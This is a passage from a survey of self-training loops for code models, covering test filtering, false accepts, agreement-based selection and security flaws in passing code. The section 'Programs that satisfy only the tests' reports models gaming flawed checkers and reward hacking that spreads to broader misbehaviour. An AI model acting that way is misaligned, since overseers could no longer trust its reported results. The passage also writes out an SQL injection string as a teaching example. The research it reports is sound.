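Haluptzok and colleagues compared checked and unchecked data that Codex had generated to train a smaller model. They did not train a GPT-Neo model on its own unchecked output, so they did not measure whether the check prevents a decline. They also ran their loop for only two rounds because of the cost. The second round used forty times as many pairs but brought only a small improvement, and they suggest that performance may have reached a plateau.

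### Passing, failing and random programs

Most programming requests are in English and have no built-in check, so in *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) had the model write tests as well as answers. They started with 250,000 Python functions from a public code collection. For each function, CodeQwen1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter code model, listed the programming concepts involved and wrote a new exercise based on them. It then wrote several answers, each with its own tests. Wei and colleagues ran the tests and kept one random passing answer per exercise. Training on 74,000 such examples raised the model's pass@1 from 45.7% to 67.1% on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with extensive tests.

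To find out how much the filter contributed, they repeated the process with fewer starting functions and changed only the rule for choosing answers.

| Answers used for training | Number of examples | Share passing their own tests | HumanEval+ pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.7% |
| Failing only | 15,600 | 0% | 57.9% |
| Random, same number | 15,600 | 24.2% | 61.6% |
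| Random, all exercises | 27,700 | 24.1% | 61.6% |
| Passing only | 15,600 | 100% | 65.2% |

The model trained on passing answers did best and the one trained on failing answers did worst, with random answers in between, as one would expect if correct training data helps. The random set was almost twice as large as the passing set, so filtering helped more than the extra data did. But the differences are small in absolute terms. Out of 164 problems, training on random answers solved six more than training on failing answers, and training on passing answers solved another six.

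Training only on answers that failed their tests still helped the model solve 20 more problems, compared with 32 more when it trained on passing answers. Some of the failing answers may have been correct, since Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the tests, which the model wrote itself, can be wrong. The main reason is more likely that CodeQwen1.5-7B had not been trained to follow instructions. Exercises with answers teach such a model what a reply should look like, even when the answers are wrong.

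A model can learn this only once, so the gain from a first round is weak evidence about the gain from a second. The ablation also can't show whether errors build up, because all four training sets contain programs by the same starting model. The model trained on failing answers never wrote the next set, and its mistakes might have grown from round to round or levelled off. The 3.6-point advantage of training on passing answers rather than random ones could therefore widen or shrink in a longer loop.

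### Five rounds on the same 374 problems

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct test because it compares loops with and without a filter, each run for five rounds. The experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and MBPP, a collection of simple Python problems with tests. In each round the model wrote 32 programs for each of 374 training problems. One loop trained on all the programs and another only on those that passed. Each round continued training the previous round's model, using only the new data.

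Amin and colleagues measured pass@1 and pass@32 on the training problems. For each problem in the separate test set, they generated one program by always taking the model's most likely next token.

| Training data | Training pass@1 | Training pass@32 | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.227 | 0.698 | 0.274 |
| All of the model's programs, five rounds | 0.227 | 0.396 | 0.194 |
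| Passing programs only, five rounds | 0.626 | 0.690 | 0.320 |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.258 |

The unfiltered loop collapsed by both criteria. Its test score fell by 8 points, and the number of training problems it could solve within 32 attempts dropped from about 261 to 148. Its training pass@1, however, did not change. Drift and sharpening can produce this pattern by leaving the model with a single program per problem, which is correct for only some of the problems.

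With the filter, the test score rose by 4.6 points. On the training problems, pass@1 nearly tripled over five rounds, while pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, went from 70% to 69%. Among the problems solved at least once, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from about a third to about nine in ten. The model became much more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it did not become able to solve more of them.

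Sheen and Zhou's analysis predicted this limit. A problem on which all 32 programs fail adds nothing to the next round's training data, so the model can learn to solve it only by training on other problems.

Most of the improvement was also specific to the training problems, where pass@1 rose by 40 points. The model had seen its own passing solutions to those problems in every round and could partly memorise them. The effect was stronger when the model trained on human-written solutions. After one round, it solved nearly every training problem but did worse on the test than the starting model. Amin and colleagues suggest that 374 problems were too few for the model to generalise from.

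A model may also learn more easily from programs that resemble what it already writes. Wei and colleagues found that StarCoder2-15B, a 15-billion-parameter code model, reached 55.5% on HumanEval+ after training on its own checked answers but 53.0% after training on those of a somewhat stronger model. When the other model was much stronger than the one being trained, they found that training on the stronger model's answers worked better.

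### Adding outside answers to the failed problems

Amin and colleagues' main proposal is an algorithm for getting past this limit. It resembles boosting, a classic method that builds an accurate classifier out of many weak ones by concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Each round has these steps:

1. The model makes k attempts at every problem, and an exact check sorts right from wrong. If at least one attempt is right, a correct program enters the training data.
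2. Problems on which every attempt failed go to an outside source, such as a group of human programmers, which supplies one answer to each. At least a fraction β of these answers must be correct.
3. The algorithm adds all the outside answers, including the wrong ones, without checking them. Together they carry a fixed weight α.
4. The next model trains on this data and on the data from all earlier rounds.

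Suppose there are P problems. The theorem guarantees that the final model answers a randomly chosen one of them correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the number of rounds T and the number of attempts k satisfy

$$T\ge\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta}+\frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon}+1\qquad\text{and}\qquad k\ge\frac{2\ln T+\ln P}{\beta}.$$

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T. For example, the algorithm needs 58 rounds, with 141 attempts per problem in each, to reach 95% accuracy on the 374 MBPP problems when α = 0.05 and the outside source is right one time in ten.

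Data with nine wrong answers out of ten can still lead to an accurate model. The proof uses two facts. First, at least a tenth of the remaining failed problems receive a correct answer in each round, so the set of failed problems keeps shrinking. Second, the outside answers share a fixed total weight, so each one counts for more as their number falls. If 100 problems fail in one round and 50 in a later one, an answer from the later round has twice the weight. When a correct answer arrives after wrong ones, it therefore has enough weight for the next model to give it a probability of at least β. With enough attempts, the model then almost certainly finds it, and the filter adds a correct program for that problem in every round afterward.

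The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The model must exactly reproduce the proportions of answers in its training data, even for answers with a tiny weight. The check must also be exact, because if a test suite accepts a wrong program, the theorem guarantees only that the final model's programs pass the tests. The outside source must maintain its success rate on the remaining problems, however hard they are. The theorem covers only the problems in the training set, not new ones.

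Amin and colleagues raise another objection themselves. If the outside answers can also be checked, a simpler method is to keep asking the outside source about the unsolved problems and keep the answers that pass, which takes about as many rounds. They reply that people would soon run out of easy problems, whereas an improving model could help them with the hard ones by supplying nearly correct drafts. They also argue that human answers are often difficult to check automatically. This second reply is less convincing for code, because a test suite can run a person's program as easily as a model's.

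In the experiment, the "outside" answers came from the starting version of Gemma 2 2B. Amin and colleagues gave it 11,968 attempts per round, divided equally among the failed problems, which came to more than 100 attempts per problem in the first round instead of 32. For each problem they used all the correct answers, or one wrong answer if there were none. They also tried a noisier version in which half of the outside answers were wrong, and a control with the same number of attempts on randomly chosen problems.

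| Data added to the passing programs | Training pass@1 | Training pass@32 | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.626 | 0.690 | 0.320 |
| Answers to failed problems | 0.690 | 0.840 | 0.328 |
| Answers to failed problems, half of them wrong | 0.658 | 0.837 | 0.316 |
| Answers to random problems | 0.599 | 0.749 | 0.334 |

After five rounds with the extra answers, the model could solve about 314 of the training problems within 32 attempts, compared with 258 for filtering alone. Much of this gain came from using the extra answers on problems the model had failed, since using them on random problems brought the number only to about 280. The noisier answers worked almost as well, even though a substantial share of them were wrong programs.

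However, the extra solutions came from the starting model, not from a better programmer. The model found them because it had more attempts at the hard problems. The number of attempts was therefore part of what had limited filtering. One of the theorem's assumptions also failed in practice, because the share of correct outside answers fell over the rounds as the remaining problems got harder.

None of this improved the results on new problems. All the loops that used a filter ended with test scores between 0.316 and 0.334, a difference of nine of MBPP's 500 test problems, which chance could easily explain. Amin and colleagues report no clear winner. They saw a clearer benefit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 7,000 training problems, filtering alone raised the test score from 0.219 to 0.371, and adding extra answers to failed problems raised it to 0.446. The method may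 therefore generalise better with more training problems, but this experiment doesn't establish that for code.

### Six rounds with larger models

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UCoder*, ran a longer loop with larger models, the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The models wrote the problems, about 100 tests for each problem, and many candidate solutions. Wu and colleagues ran the candidates on the tests and grouped candidates that passed and failed exactly the same tests. They then chose a solution from the largest group, after removing candidates with a low rate of successful execution.

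Wu and colleagues prove that the largest group is very likely to be correct if wrong programs fail in different ways and there are enough tests. The first condition fails when wrong programs share a bug, for instance because the model misunderstands the problem in the same way each time.

The scores below are pass@1 percentages. LiveCodeBench contains recent competition problems, and BigCodeBench-Hard contains difficult tasks that use software libraries. Round 0 is the model after training on an initial set of examples.

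| Round | 7B, HumanEval+ | 7B, LiveCodeBench | 32B, HumanEval+ | 32B, LiveCodeBench | 32B, BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1 | 13.0 | 78.0 | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 15.3 | 82.3 | 17.6 | 23.6 |
| 2 | 77.4 | 14.5 | 81.1 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 21.4 | 81.1 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| 4 | 77.4 | 14.5 | 82.9 | 21.4 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 20.6 | 81.7 | 22.9 | 24.3 |
| 6 | 76.8 | 22.9 | 82.3 | 22.9 | 23.6 |

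The smallest model ended well above its round-0 scores on most benchmarks. The largest gained about 4 points on HumanEval+ in the first round and hardly anything after that. On LiveCodeBench it lost 6 points and then recovered them, and on BigCodeBench-Hard it never got back to its starting score. The 14-billion-parameter model improved clearly on the simpler benchmarks but changed little on the harder ones. Six rounds of filtered self-training therefore didn't cause a general collapse, but the improvement mostly levelled off, and did so sooner in the larger models.

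The published scores of the 7-billion-parameter model in rounds 2 and 4 are identical in all ten benchmark columns, which is very unlikely by chance and suggests a mistake in the table. The headline results use each model's best round (round 4 for the largest), and choosing the best of several fluctuating scores makes a method look better than it is. Wu and colleagues did not run an unfiltered loop for comparison, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the stability came from the filter.

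### More rounds or simply more data?

Later rounds usually add training data, so an improvement over several rounds might come from the extra data rather than from repetition. A single round with all the data might do just as well. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, tested this directly, although on a different task.

Qwen3-4B, a small general model, wrote short programs in Lua and then predicted each program's output four times. If any prediction was wrong, the program and its true output from the Lua interpreter went into the training pool. The three rounds added 300, 600 and 1,200 programs, and each round trained the starting model afresh on the whole pool. Unlike a pass/fail filter, this method trains the model on the right answer even when all its predictions were wrong.

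On a new set of 2,340 programs, the share of correct predictions rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% after the three rounds, averaged over four separate runs. Schröder then trained the starting model in a single round on 2,100 programs it had proposed itself, as many as in the three rounds together, and it reached 14.6%. The 2.1-point advantage of the three rounds was too small to be conclusive, so most of the gain seems to have come from the amount of data.

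The measured gain also depended heavily on the exam. An earlier exam consisted of 889 programs that the starting model had failed to predict. The first round raised the number of correct answers on that exam from 12 to between 92 and 131, but brought almost no improvement on the new one. When an exam contains only a model's past failures, the score can hardly fall and may rise by chance alone.

Schröder's results show that gains can continue for three rounds when each round brings new exercises and true answers. But the model learned to predict what programs print, which is a different skill from writing programs that pass tests. The same loop did not improve results on tasks in real code repositories or for a 27-billion-parameter coding agent.

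### When training on test results reverses

The clearest case of gains reversing comes from reinforcement learning. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5 on programming problems, with a reward that depended only on whether a program passed its tests. In one long run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the tests stayed the same.

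Lin used REINFORCE, a basic method that changes the probability of each sampled program in proportion to its reward. If a pass gets a reward of 1 and a fail gets 0, only passing programs influence the model, as with a filter, but the model writes new programs after every small update instead of after a full round of training. If each update made the model produce programs in exactly the proportions found among the passing samples, the pass rate could never fall. The collapse must therefore come from how the updates change the network rather than from the choice of programs.

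Lin attributes the collapse to continued training narrowing the model to brittle patterns and overwriting its general knowledge of programming. This is a plausible hypothesis, but Lin tracked only pass@1 during training, not the variety of the programs. A common safeguard, penalizing the model for moving too far from an earlier version, did not prevent the collapse.

The long run used a single random seed. In the main experiment, Lin trained each model in ten consecutive blocks of 20 steps and repeated this with several seeds. The average pass@1 of the 7-billion model at the end was:

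| Method | Final pass@1 | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

GRPO, a widely used method that scores each program relative to the average attempt, nearly doubled the final score. But within a typical block, the pass rate still ended about 17 points below its peak, the same gap as with REINFORCE. Even a stable run would show part of this gap, because the peak is the highest of 20 fluctuating values, but noise can't explain runs that end near zero. No average in the table exceeds the 25% at which the long run began, although the two set-ups may not be fully comparable.

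Early stopping ends each block near the point where the previous one peaked and continues from the best version of the model. Lin's restarts from the long run show why stopping early matters. A restart from step 50 ended at 81% after 20 further steps, while one from step 150 ended at 0%, even though both used the same tests as a reward. With GRPO, early stopping improved two of three runs, but the third still collapsed in the final block.

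## Wrong code that passes its tests

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. This function leaves out the exception:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose three tests check that the function returns True for 2024 and 2000 and False for 2023. The function passes all three and enters the training data, although it is wrong for 1900 and 2100. More tests don't necessarily help, because the function is right for all 199 years from 1901 to 2099, and only a test outside that range, such as 1900, could expose the bug.

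### How often wrong programs get through

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a DeepMind system for programming contests, includes an early measurement of how often wrong code passes its tests. For each dataset, the team took 50 problems that a model with 1 billion parameters had apparently solved, and read one accepted program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
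|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The team made the added tests by altering existing inputs. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They also removed problems with too few tests, but only from the validation and test sets, so 4% may be too optimistic for the training data. Even with the added tests, 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow.

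These percentages are shares of the accepted programs, so they depend on the model as well as the tests. For CodeContests, the team sampled up to a million programs per problem. Suppose one program in 10,000 is right and the tests accept one wrong program in 5,000 (a false accept rate of 0.02%). About two thirds of the accepted programs are then wrong, because the model's error rate is above the breakdown point. If the same tests filtered the output of a model that is right half the time, almost all the accepted programs would be right.

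Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, measured the false accept rate while cleaning the CodeContests data for a new training set. In a sample of 300 problems, 8.27% of the wrong programs passed all the existing tests. After the researchers added more tests, 2.11% still passed.

EvalPlus, a 2023 project, did something similar for HumanEval and MBPP, producing stricter versions called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. MBPP has about three tests per task, and EvalPlus generated about 105 more for each. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the code model DeepSeekCoder-6.7B solved 70.2% of MBPP but only 56.6% of MBPP+, so about a fifth of its apparent solutions failed the stricter tests. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports about 10% for the two benchmarks together, but as a share of all programs, including those that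 failed the original tests.

A program that fails an extra test isn't always wrong, because the extra tests can have errors too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found that 15.3% of the programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that passed MBPP's tests failed the extra ones. Zhang then used written rules to classify all 2,821 such programs from the model's later training runs. About 48% (uncertainty range 36% to 61%) were actually wrong. Other causes of failure included faulty extra tests, inputs that the task didn't allow and time limits. Roughly 7% of the programs that passed MBPP's tests were therefore wrong.

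Larger tasks have the same problem. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan (2026) of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, two collections of tasks from real code repositories. The tests for between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution, though these figures don't measure the share of wrong solutions that pass. Official contest tests also have gaps. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports confirmed bugs among 20,375 accepted submissions to AtCoder, a contest site.

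Most of these audits concern benchmarks, but developers also train on problems of the same kind. Amin and colleagues used MBPP problems to filter the programs in their five-round loop, so some of the programs that passed were probably wrong. Training sets with automatically generated tests could be worse, because people have usually checked them less.

### Correct programs that fail

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) points out that the share of wrong programs a test suite rejects is informative only alongside the share of correct programs it accepts. A suite that rejects every program has a false accept rate of zero, but it is useless because it also rejects every correct program.

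Stricter tests often reject more correct programs as well as more incorrect ones. The tests that Chambon and colleagues added also failed some programs labelled correct on 134 of 257 problems. They note that such a failure could mean that the new test is invalid, the label is wrong, or the problem is unsuitable for automatic checking. After they removed doubtful cases and problems with too few correct solutions, 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems remained.

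*AuraForge* (2026) compares security tests written by people with automatically generated ones. On 82 tasks where both kinds checked that a fix had the intended effect, the human-written tests rejected 12.7% of the secure programs and the generated tests rejected 3.1%. A common cause of these rejections was a test that required one particular value when a correct fix could produce another.

False rejects of this kind waste data and also unintentionally select for details such as the wording of error messages. If a test requires one exact message, the filter removes every correct program with a different one.

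### When the model writes its own tests

A developer without tests can ask the model to write them, as Wei and colleagues did in SelfCodeAlign. But the model may make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. For example, a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year may write the function above and a test that requires it to return True for 1900. The wrong function passes this test, which a correct function would fail.

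If each program faces only the tests that the model wrote alongside it, a wrong program can pass a matching wrong test, and the filter does nothing about the shared mistake. Suppose instead that each program faces a test of 1900 from a separate attempt, and that the same share m of programs and tests contain the mistake. A mistaken program then passes with probability m and a correct one with probability 1 − m. After filtering, the odds of the mistake are

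$$\frac{m'}{1-m'}=\left(\frac{m}{1-m}\right)^2.$$

If the next model learns these shares exactly, for tests as well as programs, the odds are squared again in every round.

| Share with the mistake at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

Filtering code with tests the model wrote itself favors whichever answer the model gives more often, whether or not it is correct. Such tests can therefore remove a mistake that the model makes occasionally, but they reinforce one that it makes most of the time.

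A stronger model can help by writing the tests. *CodeT* (2022) reports that, for several models, selecting programs with a stronger model's tests gave better results than using the model's own tests. But there is no stronger model to write tests for the strongest one, and a different model of similar strength may miss the same mistakes.

Zhang found some evidence of this by asking two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to read programs that had passed MBPP's tests and tell the wrong ones from the correct ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, DeepSeek scored 0.89 on programs by the 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 0.62 on its own. MiMo scored 0.79 and 0.64. Neither model did better on the other's programs than on its own, so the stronger models' mistakes seem to have been harder to spot whichever of the two was judging. This is indirect evidence about tests,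 because the models read the programs and didn't write tests for them.

### Weighting tests by credibility

Even if most self-written tests are right, requiring a program to pass them all is risky. If each of 15 tests has an independent 90% chance of being right, all 15 are right only 21% of the time. The other 79% of the time, a correct program fails at least one test.

CodeDPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, estimates which tests deserve trust. For each problem, a large code model called DeepSeekCoder-v2 wrote 15 programs and 15 tests. Every program and every test started with a score of 1. The researchers then updated each program's score from the tests it passed:

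$$\text{new score}(c)=(1-d)\cdot\text{score}(c)+d\sum_{t\,\text{passed by}\,c}\text{score}(t).$$

They updated each test's score in the same way from the programs that passed it, and repeated this ten times with d = 0.85. The method resembles PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it.

Suppose program 1 passes tests 1 and 2, program 2 passes only test 1, and program 3 passes only test 3. With d = 0.5, their scores after two updates are 2.69, 1.75 and 1.00. Programs 2 and 3 each pass one test, but program 2 ranks higher because program 1 also passes test 1.

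Zhang and colleagues compared this with simpler rules. They first measured how well each rule ranked programs by their true accuracy on HumanEval. They then trained DeepSeekCoder-1.3B on pairs of programs, one preferred and one rejected.

| Rule for choosing programs | Rank correlation with true accuracy | HumanEval+ score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 28.7% |
| Random pairs | – | 18.3% |
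| Trust every test | 0.61 | 29.9% |
| Count the tests passed | 0.77 | 31.1% |
| Weight tests by credibility | 0.86 | 38.0% |

Trusting every test barely improved the model, while with credibility weighting it solved about 13 more of the 164 problems. For two other models, credibility weighting beat trusting every test by 4 and 7 points. But the programs and tests came from a larger model than the ones being trained, and there was only one round of training, so these results don't show that the method would keep a self-training loop stable.

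Wrong code can also outscore correct code, because the scores measure agreement between code and tests. Suppose a model writes one correct leap-year function and two copies of a function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. All three pass a test that expects True for 2024. The correct function also passes a test that expects False for 1900, while the two wrong copies pass a mistaken test that expects True for 1900. After two updates with d = 0.5, the correct function scores 3.88 and each wrong copy scores 4.75.

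### Choosing the most common behaviour

Wu and colleagues also relied on agreement among programs in the six-round UCoder experiment. The model wrote 128 programs for each problem, and they took one from the largest group that behaved alike on the tests.

In an earlier version, Wu and colleagues grouped programs by which tests they passed. The published version compares the programs' outputs instead, so the model only has to supply inputs and can't spoil the comparison by writing a wrong expected answer.

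Their theorem puts a number on how likely the largest group is to be correct. Let n be the number of programs and T the number of tests. Suppose at least k programs are correct with probability 1 − δ, and two wrong programs give the same output on a single test with probability at most p. With enough tests,

$$P(\text{largest group is correct})\ge 1-\delta-n^2p^T.$$

There are fewer than n² pairs of wrong programs. If agreement on one test is independent of agreement on the others, each pair agrees on all T tests with probability at most p^T. The last term therefore bounds the chance that any two wrong programs land in the same group. If no two do, each wrong program is alone in its group, and two correct programs are enough to outvote it.

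With 128 programs and 100 tests, the last term is negligible when p is 0.8 and about 0.44 when p is 0.9. When p is above roughly 0.91, the term exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

Wrong programs can easily agree more often than that. A second leap-year function might reject all century years, which makes it wrong about 2000 and right about 1900. The two functions have different bugs but agree on 99% of years. At p = 0.99, pushing the last term below 5% would take more than 1,260 tests. Programs with the same bug agree on every test, so no number of tests can separate them. If 70 of the 128 programs treat every fourth year as a leap year, those 70 form the largest group, and the filter picks a wrong program.

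Zhang's results suggest that shared mistakes are common on some tasks. On the MBPP tasks that produced the most false accepts, the wrong programs for each task tended to give the same wrong output, and so did models that had not yet gone through the training. Yet on the worst task, all 55 wrong programs had different code.

Choosing by agreement seems to help on average, even though its guarantee can fail. Wu and colleagues compared it with random choice among programs that ran successfully, on ten benchmark scores for each of three model sizes. Agreement scored better in 22 of the 30 comparisons. It probably helps less on hard problems, where few programs are correct. *CodeT*, which also uses agreement among programs and tests, reports a gain of 7.4 points on introductory APPS problems but no significant gain on competition-level ones.

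### Programs that satisfy only the tests

The wrong programs described so far have been genuine attempts at the task. Training can also favour programs that exploit a gap in the tests without doing the task. Suppose 99% of a model's attempts at a hard problem are genuine, and 1% of those pass. The other 1% of attempts exploit a gap and always pass. About half of the accepted programs are then exploits. This share is larger for harder problems, because fewer genuine attempts pass.

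Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by deliberately adding flaws to a checker. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The task was arithmetic with decimals, not programming, so they could compare the flawed reward with the true answer at every step.

Moderate random errors in the checker slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. The result was similar when the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the model learned to use another format. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker also accepted answers that were only close to correct, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and the model stopped improving.

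In another version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The damage depended on how the model behaved when it used that word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, though its accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model began to write code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues also found that the false accept rate at the start of training did not reliably predict the outcome, because a flaw that is rare at first can become common once the model learns to use it.

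Zhang cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that learns to cheat its tests can go on to misbehave more broadly. Zhang also cites Beigi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model with a flawed reward and measured its internal activity. Under an accurate reward, cheating fell to 3%, but the ability to cheat remained. Neither result necessarily applies to honest mistakes such as the leap-year bug, which don't involve cheating.

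### Which errors grow over rounds

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in the filter. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the program is right or wrong, while a systematic error depends on some other feature of the program. The paper notes that a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

A fault in the test machine that affects all programs equally reduces the amount of data but doesn't change the proportions among the programs that would otherwise pass. But a tight time limit removes slow programs more often, so it selects for speed.

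If a wrong program always passes the tests, its share rises as failing programs are removed. It then keeps rising if the tests sometimes reject correct programs. If they never do, the share levels off unless drift or sharpening favours the bug.

Zhang tested whether the share of such false accepts grows during training. The experiment used GRPO to train three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP tasks. One version of each model received rewards from the original tests, and the other from the extra tests. In the Qwen model trained on the original tests, false accepts made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The share didn't grow in the other two models either. Zhang then trained those two for 800 steps instead of 400 and again found no growth, though the experiment could have missed a modest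 rise in one of them.

During training, the Qwen model's pass rate was 8.4 points higher on the original tests than on the stricter ones. On new tasks, however, the model trained with the original tests ended only 0.2 points behind the one trained with the stricter tests, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. Training seems to have preserved mistakes the model already made without teaching it many new ones. Wrong programs that passed earned the same reward as correct ones. In 12% of the groups of attempts with at least one passing program, every program that passed was wrong.

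These were small models writing short functions, trained in single runs rather than repeated rounds of generation and retraining. Zhang cites other studies in which models exploited grading criteria more as training went on and checking became less reliable as programs got longer.

The false accepts were also concentrated in a minority of tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and flagged the 77 of 250 tasks where at least one program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks were false accepts, compared with 2% on the rest. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would have removed about half of all false accepts.

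## Security weaknesses in code that passes its tests

A website stores its users' names and email addresses in a database and needs a function that looks up the address for a given name. A model writes this version, where `db` is the connection to the database:

```python
def find_email(db, name):
    query = f"SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
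```

The function inserts the name into a database query written in SQL and returns the matching addresses. Suppose the tests use a table that contains Alice and Bob, and check that looking up Alice returns her address, looking up Bob returns his, and looking up Carol returns nothing. The function passes all three tests and enters the training data.

Now a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` into the name field. The apostrophe after the x closes the quoted name, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. It returns every row where the name is x or where 1 equals 1, which is the whole table. This attack is called SQL injection. The standard defence sends the name separately, so that the database never treats it as part of the command:

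```python
def find_email(db, name):
    query = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The three tests give the same results for these versions because they cover only the intended use of the function. An attacker looks for an input that nobody had in mind. A bug that affects one input in a million hardly matters in normal use, but a security weakness that rare can be as dangerous as one that any input triggers, because the attacker chooses the input.

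*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes two real cases. Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices, once served its error log through a route that skipped the login check. A test that fetches the log and checks its contents would pass, even though anyone on the network could fetch the log without logging in. The other program, html-sanitizer, removes dangerous markup from text before a website displays it, but it converted unusual characters to their ordinary equivalents after cleaning the text instead of before. An attacker could write a script tag in full-width characters, which looked harmless during cleaning and became a working tag afterwards.

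### Running both kinds of test on the same program

Researchers measure how often this happens by running functional tests and security tests on the same programs. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero and colleagues asked 11 models from early 2025 to write the server side of web applications. They combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to get 392 tasks. One application is a calculator. A short Python solution passes the user's text to the function `eval`, which works out 2 + 3 correctly but also runs any other Python code an attacker sends.

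Vero and colleagues attacked the finished programs instead of only inspecting their code. The best model passed the functional tests on 60% of the tasks, but no model produced programs that both passed and withstood the attacks on more than 35%. The attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the functional tests. A program can withstand these attacks and still be vulnerable to others, so the true share of secure programs may be lower.

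Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on changes to existing software. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and barely reading the code that comes back. Their benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 requests for features in large Python projects. They built each task from a real security fix in the project's history:

1. They went back to the version just before the fix, in which the feature worked but had a security weakness.
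2. An AI agent deleted the feature, and another wrote a request for it that described what it should do without mentioning security.
3. The functional tests came from the old version and the security tests from the fix.
4. They kept the task only if the old version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both.

Every task therefore has at least one insecure solution, written by a person, that a functional filter would accept. The tasks have 67 functional tests on average, so a shortage of tests does not by itself explain why the weaknesses got through. But SusVibes includes only features where people had already made a security mistake, so models probably make more mistakes on them than on everyday code.

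Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of models and agents. Claude 4 Sonnet with the agent SWE-agent had the highest functional pass rate, at 57% of the tasks. It passed both the functional and the security tests on only 11.8%, so about four out of five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

Other benchmarks cover smaller pieces of code or fewer types of weakness than SusVibes. According to Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the tasks in Peng and colleagues' CWEval need about 10 lines in a single file and cover 31 types of weakness. Chen and colleagues' SecureAgentBench uses whole projects but covers only 11 types. SusVibes covers 79 types, and its reference solutions average 175 lines.

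The most recent scores come from Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools and runs a leaderboard on a 200-task version of SusVibes. In the spring of 2026, Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* compared 13 combinations and found a median gap of 45 points between the functional score and the security score. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* added GPT-5.5 in April, and Compagna added Anthropic's newest models in September. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives the scores for OpenAI's newest models. The last column below is the security score divided by the functional score, which gives the share of programs kept by a functional filter that would also be secure.

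| Model and agent | Passes functional tests | Passes both kinds | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent (original study) | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
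| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Security has improved, with the best score rising from 24.0% in April to 37.4% in September. But even the newest models' working programs were more often insecure than secure.

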